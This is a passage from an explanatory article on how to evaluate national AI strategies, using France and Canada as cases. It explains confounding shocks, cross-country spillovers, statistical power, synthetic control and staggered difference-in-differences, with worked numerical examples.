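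Where these scores are 0.10 higher, the share of working-age people using generative AI is, on average, 19 percentage points higher. So even if two countries had identical policies, we would expect a gap of 0.05 in their scores to come with a gap of nearly 10 points in use. Few strategies could plausibly have an effect that large. The relationship is a correlation and may partly reflect income, but richer countries were also the first to publish strategies, so the comparison would still be biased. For outcomes such as firms' use of AI, unequal exposure therefore tends to make early strategies look better than they were. If AI reduced the number of entry-level office jobs, unequal exposure would make early strategies look worse on that outcome.

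One remedy is to pick comparison countries that had a similar mix of jobs before 2022, but this is difficult. Murugan and colleagues could not score Canada or China because they lacked detailed employment data. Countries can also be exposed indirectly. Tajikistan's own jobs are less exposed than average, but many Tajik households depend on jobs in Russia, and remittances from Russia equal 37% of Tajikistan's GDP.

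Even countries with similar jobs can respond differently to generative AI. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of 35 European countries, found that workers in exposed occupations drive up national use, and that the link between exposure and use is much steeper in some countries than in others. It is steeper where workplace training is more common, for example. Adjusting for training when comparing countries could remove part of the effect an evaluator wants to measure, because many strategies pay for training.

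The falling price of AI is another shock that reaches every country. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years. In January 2025, getting 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

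The French government wants the share of firms using off-the-shelf AI to rise from 15% in 2025 to 40% in 2030. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls more slowly as time passes, at 4.7-fold a year after two years. At that rate, AI of a fixed quality would be more than 2,000 times cheaper after five years, and many French firms would surely start using it without any help from the state. Firms in other countries face much the same prices, so a comparison removes this effect if the price cut leads a similar share of firms in each country to adopt AI. That condition fails if price was the only obstacle for a much larger share of firms in one country than in another.

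Private investment is hard to account for because it affects a country's AI results and is also something a strategy may aim to increase. According to Stanford HAI, private investors put US$285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, about 14 times the federal government's AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024 combined. In France, AI startups raised nearly €2 billion in 2024, while the state paid out €289 million in two and a half years under the second phase of its strategy. An evaluator who ignores private investment may credit the strategy with the results of a global boom, and so tends to overestimate its effect. But the French government uses the amount that AI startups raise as one of its own indicators, so an evaluator who holds investment constant would exclude one of the strategy's intended effects and tend to underestimate the total.

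Governments also adopt other policies alongside their AI strategies. The French president announced France 2030, a €54 billion plan for industry and innovation, in October 2021, a month before the government announced the second phase of its AI strategy. The AI budget was about 2% of the plan. A comparison of France with other countries since 2021 would also include the effects of the other 98%, and any benefits from that spending would make the AI strategy look better.

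Other policies can make an AI strategy look less effective than it is. The EU's data protection regulation took effect in May 2018, two months after France launched the first phase of its AI strategy. If the regulation discouraged firms from developing AI, comparing France with countries outside the EU would understate the strategy's effect. Comparing France with other EU members avoids this problem, but at least 16 of them already had their own strategies on Brookings' list.

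A shock can even change the strategy. After the release of ChatGPT, the French government made generative AI a new priority of the strategy's second phase and cut the planned budget for the AI Clusters from €450 million to €360 million, according to the Cour des comptes. France's policy was partly a response to the shock, which makes it even harder to separate their effects.

### When one country's policy affects another

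So far, Y(1) and Y(0) have stood for a country's outcome with and without its own strategy. This notation assumes that other countries' strategies make no difference. Suppose there are N countries, and dᵢ is 1 if country i adopts a strategy and 0 if it does not. In general, a country's outcome could depend on every country's choice:

Yᵢ(d₁, d₂, …, d_N)

The *no-interference* assumption is that, for every possible combination of choices,

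Yᵢ(d₁, d₂, …, d_N) = Yᵢ(dᵢ)

If a country's outcomes depend on other countries' AI strategies as well as its own, its strategy may have more than one effect. Suppose there are two countries, A and B, and Y_A(a, b) is A's outcome, where a and b are 1 if A and B respectively have a strategy and 0 if not. The effect of A's strategy is Y_A(1,0) − Y_A(0,0) if B has no strategy, and Y_A(1,1) − Y_A(0,1), which may be different, if B has one. With 40 countries, there are more than a trillion possible combinations of countries with and without strategies.

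Competition for talent is the clearest case. If countries A and B each have 1,000 AI researchers, and A's new strategy persuades 50 to move there from B, A will have 1,050 and B will have 950. An evaluator who uses B as the comparison will report an effect of 100, which is twice A's true gain of 50, even though the two countries' combined total has not changed.

Using more comparison countries reduces the bias. If A takes its 50 researchers equally from m comparison countries, each loses 50/m, and the estimate is 50 × (1 + 1/m). With ten countries it is 55, which is 10% too high. This is a good estimate of A's gain, but it doesn't measure the total gain across all countries, which is still zero.

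In Stanford HAI's data, the flows of top AI researchers and inventors for the United States and India are almost mirror images, because the United States has been the main destination for Indian talent. India would therefore make a particularly bad comparison for US talent policy. Movement between countries has slowed recently, which should make this problem smaller for newer strategies.

France's recruitment of researchers from abroad probably biased comparisons with other countries only slightly. The Cour des comptes reports that only 8% of the 150 chairs at the four first-phase AI institutes, or about 12 people, were international, and that efforts to attract researchers from abroad fell short of their aims. However, the 8% excludes any researchers whom a chair persuaded to stay in Paris instead of moving to a city such as London or Zurich, which would also affect the comparison.

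Papers and models that cross borders make a strategy's effect look smaller than it is. In the first phase of the French strategy, a project called BigScience developed Bloom, a language model that performed about as well as its contemporary GPT-3. Its developers released it for anyone to download, including people in countries that an evaluator might compare with France. If a strategy like this raised some measure of AI use by 10 points at home and 6 points in the comparison country, the estimated effect would be only 4 points.

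AI advances spread readily between countries. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. Liu and colleagues found that, after a country adopts AI policies, a larger share of the citations to its AI patents comes from abroad. Successful support for open research could therefore look like a failure in a comparison between countries, because other countries benefited from it too.

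Governments also copy each other. Faveri and Bhasin describe later adopters drawing lessons from the first ones, which may partly explain why so many strategies support the same things. The Cour des comptes says the French approach of combining a public supercomputer with support engineers and research projects helped inspire the European Commission's later computing programmes. Firms in other EU countries can use those programmes, so a country that an evaluator treats as having no such policy may have received a version of the French one. If that version works, the comparison will understate the effect of the French policy.

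An evaluator can reduce interference by choosing comparison countries that have few links to the adopter, such as migration or joint research. But the countries with the fewest links to France, for example, also tend to be the least like it, so reducing interference this way usually increases selection bias and makes exposure more unequal.

### Effects too small to detect

Even if an evaluator solved all of these problems, the estimates would still be noisy. An estimate's *standard error* measures how much it would typically vary by chance. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. They also usually want an 80% chance of getting a significant result when there is an effect, which requires the true effect to be another 0.84 standard errors from zero. The *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true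 effect that meets both criteria, is therefore about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors.

The Cour des comptes puts the French state's budget for the second phase at €1.1 billion over three years, or about €0.37 billion a year. That is about 0.013% of France's GDP of roughly €2.9 trillion. If every euro added ten euros to annual output, which would be a very high return, GDP would be about 0.13% higher.

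The gap in annual growth between two rich countries often changes by a percentage point or more from year to year. If the standard error is 1 point, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 points, about 22 times the tenfold return.

More years of data help only to a limited extent. With ten years before the strategy and five after, and a gap that varies independently each year by about 1 point, the standard error of the change in average growth is √(1/10 + 1/5), or 0.55 points. The minimum detectable effect is then about 1.5 points a year. But a one-off rise of 0.13% in GDP, spread over five years, adds 0.026 points a year to growth. Even the 3% gain that the Canadian government hopes for would add 0.6 points a year over five years, so an evaluator would probably miss it.

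Pooling countries does not solve the problem either. If each country with a strategy provided an independent estimate with a standard error of 1 point, detecting an effect of 0.13 points would take about 460 countries, and only 95 have a strategy. In practice, pooling is even less precise because countries share booms and recessions, so their estimates are not independent.

A finding of no significant effect on GDP is therefore almost no evidence against a strategy of this size. A significant result would not be much better evidence. With a true effect of 0.13 points and a standard error of 1 point, an estimate has to be at least 1.96 points in either direction to count as significant, which is 15 times the true effect. About a third of the significant estimates would also have the wrong sign. If researchers and ministries mostly publicise significant positive results, the published effects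 will be far too high. Evaluators can use placebo tests, which apply the same analysis to countries that adopted no strategy, to check how often noise alone produces such results.

Effects are much easier to detect in outcomes close to the spending. Inria, the French national computer science institute, estimates that the four AI institutes and their partners funded nearly 500 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in four years. The Cour des comptes counts more than 4,000 researchers working on AI in France, so 500 is equivalent to about 12% of them. If a study could estimate the change in the number of AI researchers with a standard error of 3%, the minimum detectable effect would be 8.4%, and the study would probably detect an increase of 12%. But if half of the 500 would have worked on AI in France without the money, the true effect would be about 6%, or two standard errors, and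 the study would have about an even chance of detecting it.

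## Synthetic control: building a comparison country

Few rich countries have gone without an AI strategy, and any one of them will differ from Canada or France in some way that matters. *Synthetic control* combines several imperfect comparison countries into a better one. Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the method in 2003 to study what terrorism cost the economy of Spain's Basque Country. Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller developed it further in a 2010 study of California's tobacco control programme.

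### Choosing the weights

Researchers start with a *donor pool*, the untreated countries from which they will build the comparison. For the treated country and every donor, they collect the outcome over many years before the policy, plus other *predictors* that help to forecast it, such as income or the number of computer science graduates. They then give each donor j a weight wⱼ. If Y₁ₜ is the treated country's outcome in year t, and Yⱼₜ is donor j's, the estimate is:

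estimated effect in year t = Y₁ₜ − Σⱼ wⱼYⱼₜ

The weights cannot be negative and must sum to one, so the comparison is an average of real countries. Within those limits, researchers pick the weights that make the two sides as alike as possible before the policy, by minimising

Σₕ vₕ (Xₕ₁ − Σⱼ wⱼXₕⱼ)²

Here Xₕⱼ is the value of predictor h in country j, and vₕ is the importance of matching that predictor. In *Using Synthetic Controls*, a review of the method, Abadie (2021) describes a way to choose the v's by fitting the country weights on the first half of the pre-policy years and keeping the v's whose weights best predict the outcome in the second half.

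Suppose the outcome is the percentage of firms using AI, and there are two donors.

| Country | Year 1 (before) | Year 2 (before) | Year 3 (after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor A | 8 | 10 | 13 |
| Donor B | 14 | 16 | 19 |
| Synthetic control (⅔ A + ⅓ B) | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| Treated country | 10 | 12 | 18 |

With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the synthetic control matches the treated country exactly in both earlier years. The 3-point gap in year 3 is the estimated effect. A plain average of A and B would have given 16 in year 3 and an effect of 2, but that average was a point too high before the policy.

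Abadie's main real example is the effect of the 1990 reunification on West Germany's GDP per head. The synthetic West Germany is 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% Netherlands, and the other 11 donor countries get no weight. Its average GDP per head in the decade before reunification was $15,802, compared with $15,809 for the real West Germany and $13,669 for the simple average of the 16 donors.

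One advantage of synthetic control is that a reader who knows something about Austria can judge whether it belongs in the comparison. Ordinary regression also implies a weight for each country, but researchers rarely calculate them. When Abadie calculated them for West Germany, he found negative weights for Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain, so a Greek recession would have raised the estimate of what West Germany would have produced without reunification.

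The weights depend only on data from before the policy, so a government could publish them on the day it launches a strategy. Nobody could then accuse its evaluators of choosing the donors that gave the best result.

### Why the fit before the policy matters

The usual justification for the method is a model of what each country's outcome would be without the policy:

Yⱼₜ(0) = δₜ + θₜZⱼ + λₜμⱼ + εⱼₜ

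The first term, δₜ, is a shock that hits every country equally. Zⱼ stands for characteristics that researchers can measure and μⱼ for ones they can't, such as how willing a country's managers are to try new software. The importance of both can change over time, through θₜ and λₜ, and the last term is noise.

Researchers cannot match countries on μ directly. But if a weighted average of donors follows the treated country closely through many years in which λ was changing, its μ is probably similar to the treated country's, because otherwise their outcomes would have diverged. Abadie reports that, when the fit is good, the possible bias falls with the number of pre-policy years and grows with the noise and the number of donors. The number of donors matters because, with many donors and few years, researchers can find a good match by luck.

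Ferman and Pinto (2019) showed in *Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Pre-Treatment Fit* that when a synthetic control imperfectly matches the country before adoption, and adoption is related to unobserved confounders, the estimate is generally biased even with an unlimited number of earlier years.

The model also implies a problem specific to AI. Before late 2022, generative AI had almost no influence on the share of firms using AI, so its λ was close to zero. Two countries could therefore have identical records up to then but very different exposure to generative AI. Matching on past outcomes would miss this difference, so a researcher would also have to match countries on their mix of jobs.

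Abadie sets several other conditions:

- The effect must be large relative to the noise that is specific to the treated country. Volatility that the donors share drops out of the comparison.
- Donors must resemble the treated country, must not adopt a similar policy during the study, and must not suffer large shocks of their own.
- People must not react before the start date, or researchers must use an earlier one.
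- The policy must not affect the donors.
- The treated country must lie within the range of the donors. A weighted average of countries at 8 and 14 can be 10 but never 16.
- The data must cover many years before the policy and enough years after it for the effect to appear.

Researchers can partly test whether a synthetic control is credible. Abadie refitted the weights as if German reunification had happened in 1980. The synthetic West Germany still tracked the real one until about 1990, when a gap opened. He also removed each of the five contributing countries in turn, and the estimated effect stayed negative every time.

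### When a donor adopts a strategy too

In the example above, suppose donor B launched its own AI strategy at the same time, and that this raised B's figure by 3 points. B would otherwise have been at 16 in year 3. The clean synthetic control would have been ⅔ × 13 + ⅓ × 16 = 14, so the true effect on the treated country is 4 points and the estimate of 3 is too low. Di Stefano and Mellace (2024), in *The inclusive synthetic control method*, give the general rule. When the fit is otherwise good,

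estimated effect = true effect − Σⱼ wⱼ × (effect on donor j)

which here is 4 − ⅓ × 3 = 3. The same rule covers spillovers. If the treated country's strategy had instead drawn researchers away from B and cost it 3 points, the estimate would have been 5.

Dropping B leaves only A, which was 2 points behind the treated country in both earlier years. The estimate becomes 18 − 13 = 5, which is as far from the truth as before, but in the other direction. Di Stefano and Mellace found a similar problem in the German example, where Austria may have suffered from reunification. When they excluded Austria, the fit got much worse, and the estimated losses were on average about 42% larger than with their own method.

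Their method keeps the affected donors and corrects for the effects on them. Researchers also build a synthetic control for each affected donor, with the treated country in its donor pool, and then solve the resulting equations for all the effects together. This requires that some donors are unaffected, that researchers know in advance which ones are affected, and that each affected donor has a good synthetic control. The example doesn't meet the last requirement, because no weighted average of A and the treated country can match B, which was above both in the earlier years.

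Researchers can miss spillovers even when they look for them. The 2010 study of California's cigarette tax left out 12 states that might have been affected or had similar policies. In *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects*, Cao and Dowd (2019) still found evidence of spillovers among the 38 remaining donor states. Nevada mattered most, because it had a large weight and Californians could buy cheaper cigarettes there. After correcting for spillovers, they estimated a smaller effect of the tax in each of the first four years.

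They also warn that synthetic control can be more vulnerable to spillovers than a simple average, because it concentrates weight on a few donors, and these may be the most affected. This is a serious worry for AI, because the countries most like Canada also tend to have the closest links to Canada.

### Placebo tests with few countries

One treated country provides only one estimate, so researchers usually run a placebo test to judge whether the gap could be noise. They pretend that each donor country in turn adopted the policy, build a synthetic control for it from the other countries, and record the gap.

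Some donors are hard to match even before the policy, and their later gaps will be large for that reason alone. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller therefore divide the typical gap after the policy by the typical gap before it. If the treated country's gap was 0.5 points before and 3 points after, its ratio is 6. A donor with gaps of 2 and 4 has a larger gap afterwards, but a ratio of only 2.

The p-value is the share of all the countries, including the treated one, whose ratio is at least as large as the treated country's. With 19 donors there are 20 ratios, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. With 18 donors it is 1/19, or 0.053, so even an enormous effect could not be significant at the 5% level. Lei and Sudijono (2024), in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, point out that the Basque and German studies both had too few regions or countries to reach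 that level. In the California study, California ranked first among 39 states, for a p-value of 1/39, or 0.026.

Lei and Sudijono propose a test that leaves out two units at a time instead of one, which gives many more comparisons and finer-grained p-values. It can detect effects in samples where the ordinary test never could, but its guarantee against false positives is weaker.

Both tests treat every country as equally likely to have adopted the policy. Lei and Sudijono found that the California result might no longer be significant if states' chances of adopting differed from an equal share by a factor of more than about 1.4. Canada's chance of being the first country to publish an AI strategy was surely more than 1.4 times the average country's, given its universities and existing AI research programme.

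### Two variants for a poor fit

When no weighted average of donors fits well, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller advise against using synthetic control at all. Two newer methods relax this.

*Augmented synthetic control*, from Ben-Michael, Feller and Rothstein (2018), in *The Augmented Synthetic Control Method*, adds a correction for the mismatch:

estimated Y₁(0) = Σⱼ wⱼYⱼ + (m₁ − Σⱼ wⱼmⱼ)

Here m is a forecast, fit on the donors, of each country's post-policy outcome from its earlier outcomes. Suppose a country C scored 16 and 18 before its strategy and 24 after, and the only donors are A and B from the example. The best ordinary synthetic control is B alone, which scored 2 points below C in both earlier years and 19 after, so the estimated effect is 24 − 19 = 5. Both donors ended 3 points above their year 2 score, so a simple forecast adds 3 points to each country's year 2 score, which gives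 21 for C and 19 for B. The correction adds the 2-point difference between these forecasts to the counterfactual, which reduces the estimated effect to 3.

The same answer comes from giving B a weight of 4/3 and A a weight of −1/3. The method therefore extrapolates, assuming that the pattern between A and B continues beyond B. Ben-Michael and his co-authors limit the extrapolation by penalising weights that are far from the ordinary synthetic control weights.

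*Synthetic difference-in-differences*, from Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues (2018), in *Synthetic Difference in Differences*, requires only that the weighted donors move in parallel with the treated country, not that they reach the same level. It also weights the earlier years, favouring those that best predict the donors' later outcomes. The estimate is the treated country's change minus the weighted donors' change:

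estimated effect = (Y₁,after − Y₁,before) − Σⱼ wⱼ(Yⱼ,after − Yⱼ,before)

"Before" means the weighted average of the earlier years. For country C, with year 2 as the baseline, the difference is 6 − 3 = 3.

The choice of method can matter a great deal. Arkhangelsky and colleagues estimated the effect of California's cigarette tax in three ways, using the same data:

| Method | Effect on annual sales (packs per person) | Standard error |
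|---|---|---|
| Ordinary difference-in-differences | −27.4 | 16.4 |
| Synthetic control | −19.8 | 7.7 |
| Synthetic difference-in-differences | −13.4 | 7.6 |

They argue that the last estimate is often the most credible. It is half the size of the first and, at 1.8 standard errors from zero, just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Both variants help when the treated country starts out ahead of its donors, but neither removes contamination from donors that adopt their own strategies or makes a tiny effect on GDP detectable. Augmented synthetic control also assumes that the noise after the policy is unrelated to which country adopted it. That assumption fails if a government acted because it correctly expected an AI boom.

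The variants need a lot of data too. Stewart, Hettinger and colleagues (2026), in *Small Samples and Short Panels*, simulated policies with no effect, using data modelled on US wages and teenagers' soda consumption, and checked how often each method's 95% confidence interval included zero. With one treated unit and ten or fewer comparison units, the intervals from synthetic difference-in-differences included zero only about 85% to 90% of the time, so the method produced too many false positives. The intervals became reliable at 25 comparison units. With fewer than 20 periods, the intervals from augmented synthetic control were too wide. In the shortest simulations they always included zero, so the method would have missed many real effects.

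### Three EU laws

The closest thing to a synthetic control study of AI policy concerns regulation. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), a London School of Economics discussion paper, examines the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR), the European Green Deal (its climate programme) and the AI Act, using counts of European Patent Office applications in the technologies each one targets.

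They began with simple comparisons of growth before and after each start date:

| Policy and technology | EU | United States | Rest of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: privacy and security | +23% | +47% | +40% |
| Green Deal: climate technology | +20% | +3% | +25% |
| AI Act: core AI methods | +98% | +79% | +102% |

The authors emphasise that the EU outgrew the United States in climate technology and AI, but it grew slightly more slowly than the rest of the world in both. In privacy, the EU grew more slowly than the United States overall but faster, at 71% against 44%, when they counted only patents they considered high-quality. Their filter kept patents with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three, so it may capture cross-border collaboration as much as quality.

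The paper also uses a panel of 33 countries from 2005 to 2023, but to estimate how much of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States regulation explains. The estimate is 1.7%, with a confidence interval from −4.0% to 9.7%. The paper measures regulation with a general index of product-market rules, so the result is not an estimate of the effect of any of the three policies.

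For the synthetic controls, Tomić and Dragičević treated the EU as a single unit and used 11 donors. The outcome was a patent share for each technology.

| Policy and start date | Synthetic EU | Error before the policy | Estimated effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, 2018 | US 70%, Japan 30% | 0.030 | −4.6 points | 0.25 |
| Green Deal, 2019 | US 100% | 0.122 | +12.4 points | 0.75 |
| AI Act, 2021 | US 50%, UK 22%, South Korea 19%, Switzerland 10% | 0.050 | +3.8 points | 0.58 |

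None of these effects is statistically significant. The test ranks the EU alongside 11 donors, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/12, or 0.083, and no effect could have been significant. The test therefore gives almost no support to the paper's conclusion that the three policies did not suppress innovation.

The fit is also a problem. The synthetic EU for the Green Deal consists entirely of the United States, and the authors do not treat the 12.4 points as an effect because the EU was already far ahead in climate technology. They call the fit for the AI Act adequate, but the typical error before the Act was 5 points, which is larger than the estimated effect of 3.8 if the two are on the same scale.

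Seven of the 11 donor countries, including the UK and South Korea, had published AI strategies by the end of 2018, according to Dutton. The UK and South Korea make up 41% of the synthetic EU used to evaluate the AI Act. If their strategies began to raise AI patenting in about 2021, the estimate for the EU is too low. The estimate also includes the effect of EU spending on chips and digital research, which grew so closely in step with regulation that the study could not separate the two.

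The timing limits the AI Act result even more. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, but Tomić and Dragičević date it from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 and have one year of data after that. They argue that firms reacted to the proposal, which would justify the early date. But the estimate then concerns the first months after an announcement, and many of the patents that firms filed in 2021 must have come from research that began earlier. The paper appeared in July 2026, only about two years after adoption, so even fully up-to-date patent data could have shown little of the Act's effect. Tomić and Dragičević acknowledge that one year is too short for strong claims.

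### Could it work for Canada's 2017 strategy?

Canada looks like a good candidate because it adopted first, so every other country was a potential donor in March 2017. A researcher would have to check whether any weighted average of those countries could match Canada's record.

How well a synthetic Canada can match the real one depends on the outcome. Since the first strategy was mostly about talent, the natural outcome is the number of leading AI researchers per person. But Canada may already have been near the top before the strategy, as it was in 2019. Suppose that in 2016 Canada had 10 such researchers per million people, the top country had 12 and no other donor had more than 4. The top country would need a weight of at least 75% for the average to reach 10. If that country was the United States, the synthetic Canada would consist mostly of a country that competes with Canada for the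 same researchers and had a huge private AI boom. Canada may well be easier to match on AI patents, but patents are further from what the strategy paid for.

The pool of donor countries also shrank quickly. By the time CIFAR named the first research chairs in December 2018, 17 other governments had published a strategy, including at least four of Canada's six G7 partners (the UK, France, Germany and Japan), and ten more had said they would. The clean comparison therefore ended just as one of the Canadian strategy's main programmes was starting.

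A researcher could keep more donors by counting only funded strategies. This would exclude eight of the 17 governments instead of all of them, but five of the other nine had already started to carry out their plans. There are enough countries that still have no strategy to allow a small p-value, but most of them are poor matches for Canada.

The data are better for patents than for most other outcomes. Tomić and Dragičević used an OECD database that covers applications to the European Patent Office since 1977, including about 102,000 in core AI methods, and records the countries of both inventors and applicants. A researcher could easily assemble 20 years of figures from before 2017. Official surveys of firms' use of AI mostly started later, so they provide little pre-policy data to match.

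Twenty years of patent data may still be much less useful than they seem. Abadie warns that a long series can contain a structural break, after which the old relationships between countries no longer hold. Deep learning took off in about 2012, so a country's AI patents in 2000 are probably a poor guide to how it would have fared afterwards. That leaves about five useful years, and with dozens of donor countries, a researcher could match Canada's record over five years by luck. A researcher could test the synthetic Canada by fitting the weights on the years up to 2011 and checking whether it tracks the real one from 2012 to 2016. If it does not, there is little reason to trust it after 2017.

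The countries that dropped out of the donor pool are still useful because they adopted strategies at different times. A country that published its strategy in late 2018 is a valid comparison for Canada until then, as long as nobody there reacted to the strategy before it was published and Canada's strategy did not affect that country.

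## Staggered difference-in-differences: using the order of adoption

Governments adopted AI strategies over nearly a decade, so in most years some countries had one and others would adopt one later. *Difference-in-differences* (DiD) uses this order. Researchers take the change in an outcome in countries that adopted a policy and subtract the change over the same years in countries without it. They can pool many adopters, and the comparison countries need not start at the adopters' level. But when countries adopt at different dates (*staggered adoption*), the regression that researchers long relied on can give an estimate with the wrong sign.

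### Two groups and two years

In the simplest case, one group adopts a policy between two dates and the other does not:

estimated effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

If the share of firms using AI rises from 20% to 28% among adopters and from 10% to 15% elsewhere, the estimate is 8 − 5 = 3 points. It equals the ATT if nobody reacted before the policy began and if *parallel trends* holds. This is the assumption that, without the policy, both groups would have changed by the same amount on average:

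E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | adopters] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | others]

Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) explain in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* that the parallel trends assumption allows adopters to start from a higher level, but requires their reasons for adopting to be unrelated to how fast the outcome would have grown without adoption.

Whether trends are parallel also depends on the units in which the outcome is measured. As Abadie, Angrist and colleagues (2025) point out in *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence*, trends that are parallel in logs are not parallel in levels. In the example, AI use grew by half in the countries that did not adopt a strategy. If it would also have grown by half in the adopting countries without a strategy, it would have reached 30% there, and the effect would be −2 points instead of +3. The choice between logs and levels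 matters for AI because early adopters often started ahead. Researchers rarely have a good reason to prefer one over the other.

### How the standard regression goes wrong

With many countries and adoption dates, researchers have usually fitted a regression with country and year *fixed effects*:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + φₜ + βDᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here Yᵢₜ is the outcome in country i and year t, αᵢ is a constant for each country, φₜ is a shock that affects every country equally in that year, and εᵢₜ is noise. Dᵢₜ is 1 once the country has adopted a strategy and 0 before, and β is the estimated effect. With two groups and two years, β equals the simple estimate above.

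With staggered dates, it may not. Suppose two countries would each stay at 10 without a strategy, and a strategy adds 2 points in its first year and 6 in its second.

| Country | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopter (strategy from year 2) | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Late adopter (strategy from year 3) | 10 | 10 | 12 |

Between years 1 and 2, the early adopter gains 2 points and the late adopter gains nothing, which gives the correct estimate of 2. Between years 2 and 3, the late adopter gains 2 points, but the early adopter gains 4 because its strategy is still taking effect. Using the early adopter as the comparison gives 2 − 4 = −2, although the true effect on the late adopter is +2. The regression averages the two estimates, giving 0. The true average effect over the three country-years with a strategy is 3.3.

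*Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing* (Goodman-Bacon, 2018) proved that the regression estimate is a weighted average of every two-group, two-period comparison in the data. If a new group of countries adopted a strategy each year from 2017 to 2025 and other countries never did, there would be 81 comparisons, and in 36 of them the comparison group would already have a strategy. Roth and colleagues note that economists call these comparisons "forbidden."

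The weights depend on each group's size and when it adopted, with the most weight going to countries that adopt near the middle of the data. With data for 2010 to 2025, a 2017 adopter would get about four times the weight of a 2025 adopter in comparisons with countries that never adopt. That ratio does not depend on policy and would change if the data began in 2005.

De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2018), in *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects*, derived the weight on each country-year's effect. In this example, the weights are 1 on the early adopter's first year, ½ on the late adopter's first year and −½ on the early adopter's second year, so the estimate is 2 + 1 − 3 = 0. If the early strategy had added 10 points in its second year instead of 6, the estimate would have fallen to −2.

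The problem goes away if an AI strategy's effect in each country stays constant over time, but the effect almost certainly changes, because governments such as France's have spent the money slowly.

The problem matters more in some studies than in others. Goodman-Bacon re-examined a study of US laws that let one spouse divorce without the other's consent. The regression estimate was 3 fewer suicides per million women, while the average effect after the reforms was closer to 5 fewer. For the same reforms' effect on the divorce rate, Abadie and colleagues found a much smaller discrepancy, −0.22 per 1,000 people against about −0.28, probably because many states never changed their laws. *What To Do (and Not to Do) with Causal Panel Analysis* (2023), a reanalysis of 37 political science articles, found that newer estimators gave broadly similar results to the old regression, but that many barely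 significant results became doubtful.

### Comparing only with countries that have not adopted yet

The repair is to drop the forbidden comparisons. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, estimate a separate *group-time effect* for each wave of adopters in each year:

ATT(g, t) = (change from year g − 1 to year t among countries that adopted in year g) − (the same change among countries still without a strategy in year t)

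Suppose a third country never adopts and stays at 7. The estimates are then 2 and 6 for the early adopter and 2 for the late one, all of which are correct. Researchers must still decide how to average them. Weighting every country-year equally gives 3.3. Averaging only the first-year effects, as de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's estimator does, gives 2, but this would be a poor choice for an AI strategy that spends little in its first year.

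A *stacked design* avoids the same comparisons by building a separate dataset for each wave. For the 2018 wave, a researcher might take the years 2013 to 2020 and compare the adopters with countries that adopted in 2021 or later or never adopted. The researcher does the same for the other waves, combines the datasets, and fits separate country and year effects for each dataset.

Another option is to fit the country and year effects using only country-years without a strategy, then use them to predict what the adopters' outcomes would have been without one. Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess developed this method in *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021), and Abadie and colleagues also describe it.

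These methods usually use less of the data, so their estimates are noisier. *When can we get away with using the two-way fixed effects regression?* (2025) proposes testing whether effects follow the same path in every wave, and keeping the more precise regression if they do. *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023), a survey of the field, argues that negative weights do not necessarily disqualify an estimator, because parallel trends is only an approximation. This is reasonable when effects barely change over time. For AI strategies, it is safer to report estimates from both the regression and these methods, and to explain any large gap between them.

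### What the repairs leave unsolved

All of these methods assume parallel trends, so none corrects for the bias that arises when governments adopt a strategy because they expect their AI sector to grow. Suppose the early adopter would have gained 1 point a year without a strategy, while the comparison country stayed flat. The estimated effects would then be 3 and 8 instead of 2 and 6. If the strategy had no effect, the estimates would be 1 and 2, which could be mistaken for the effect of a policy that is gradually starting to work.

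Using later adopters as the comparison group helps somewhat, because they also chose to adopt a strategy eventually. But the reasons one government acted in 2018 and another in 2023 may also affect the outcomes, which would leave some bias.

The comparison group also shrinks as more countries adopt. By Faveri and Bhasin's counts, 46 countries published their first strategy between 2021 and 2025. All 46 could serve as comparisons for a 2018 adopter up to 2020, but only 27 still had no strategy at the end of 2022, and all had one by the end of 2025. From then on, only countries without any strategy can serve as comparisons. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) explains that if every country eventually adopts, researchers have to discard the years after the last group adopts, because no country without a strategy remains for comparison.

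The countries that never adopted are very different from the rest, but without them a steadily growing effect cannot be separated from a steady trend that already existed. When Abadie and colleagues dropped the never-adopters from the divorce data, the estimated path of effects tilted substantially up or down depending on which extra year before the reform they set to zero.

Estimates of longer-run effects also use fewer countries. In data that end in 2025, only countries that adopted in 2017 have eight years of follow-up. Suppose strategies add a constant 1 point in early adopters and a constant 4 points in an equal number of late adopters. The average effect would be 2.5 points in the first year and 1 point in later years that only the early adopters have reached, so the effect would seem to fade even though it hadn't changed in any country. Researchers can avoid this by following the same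 countries throughout.

### Why passing a pre-trend test proves little

Researchers cannot check parallel trends after adoption, so they usually check whether outcomes in adopting and other countries moved in parallel before it. They estimate the gap between the two groups in each earlier year, relative to the gap in the year just before adoption, and are reassured if none of these estimates is statistically significant.

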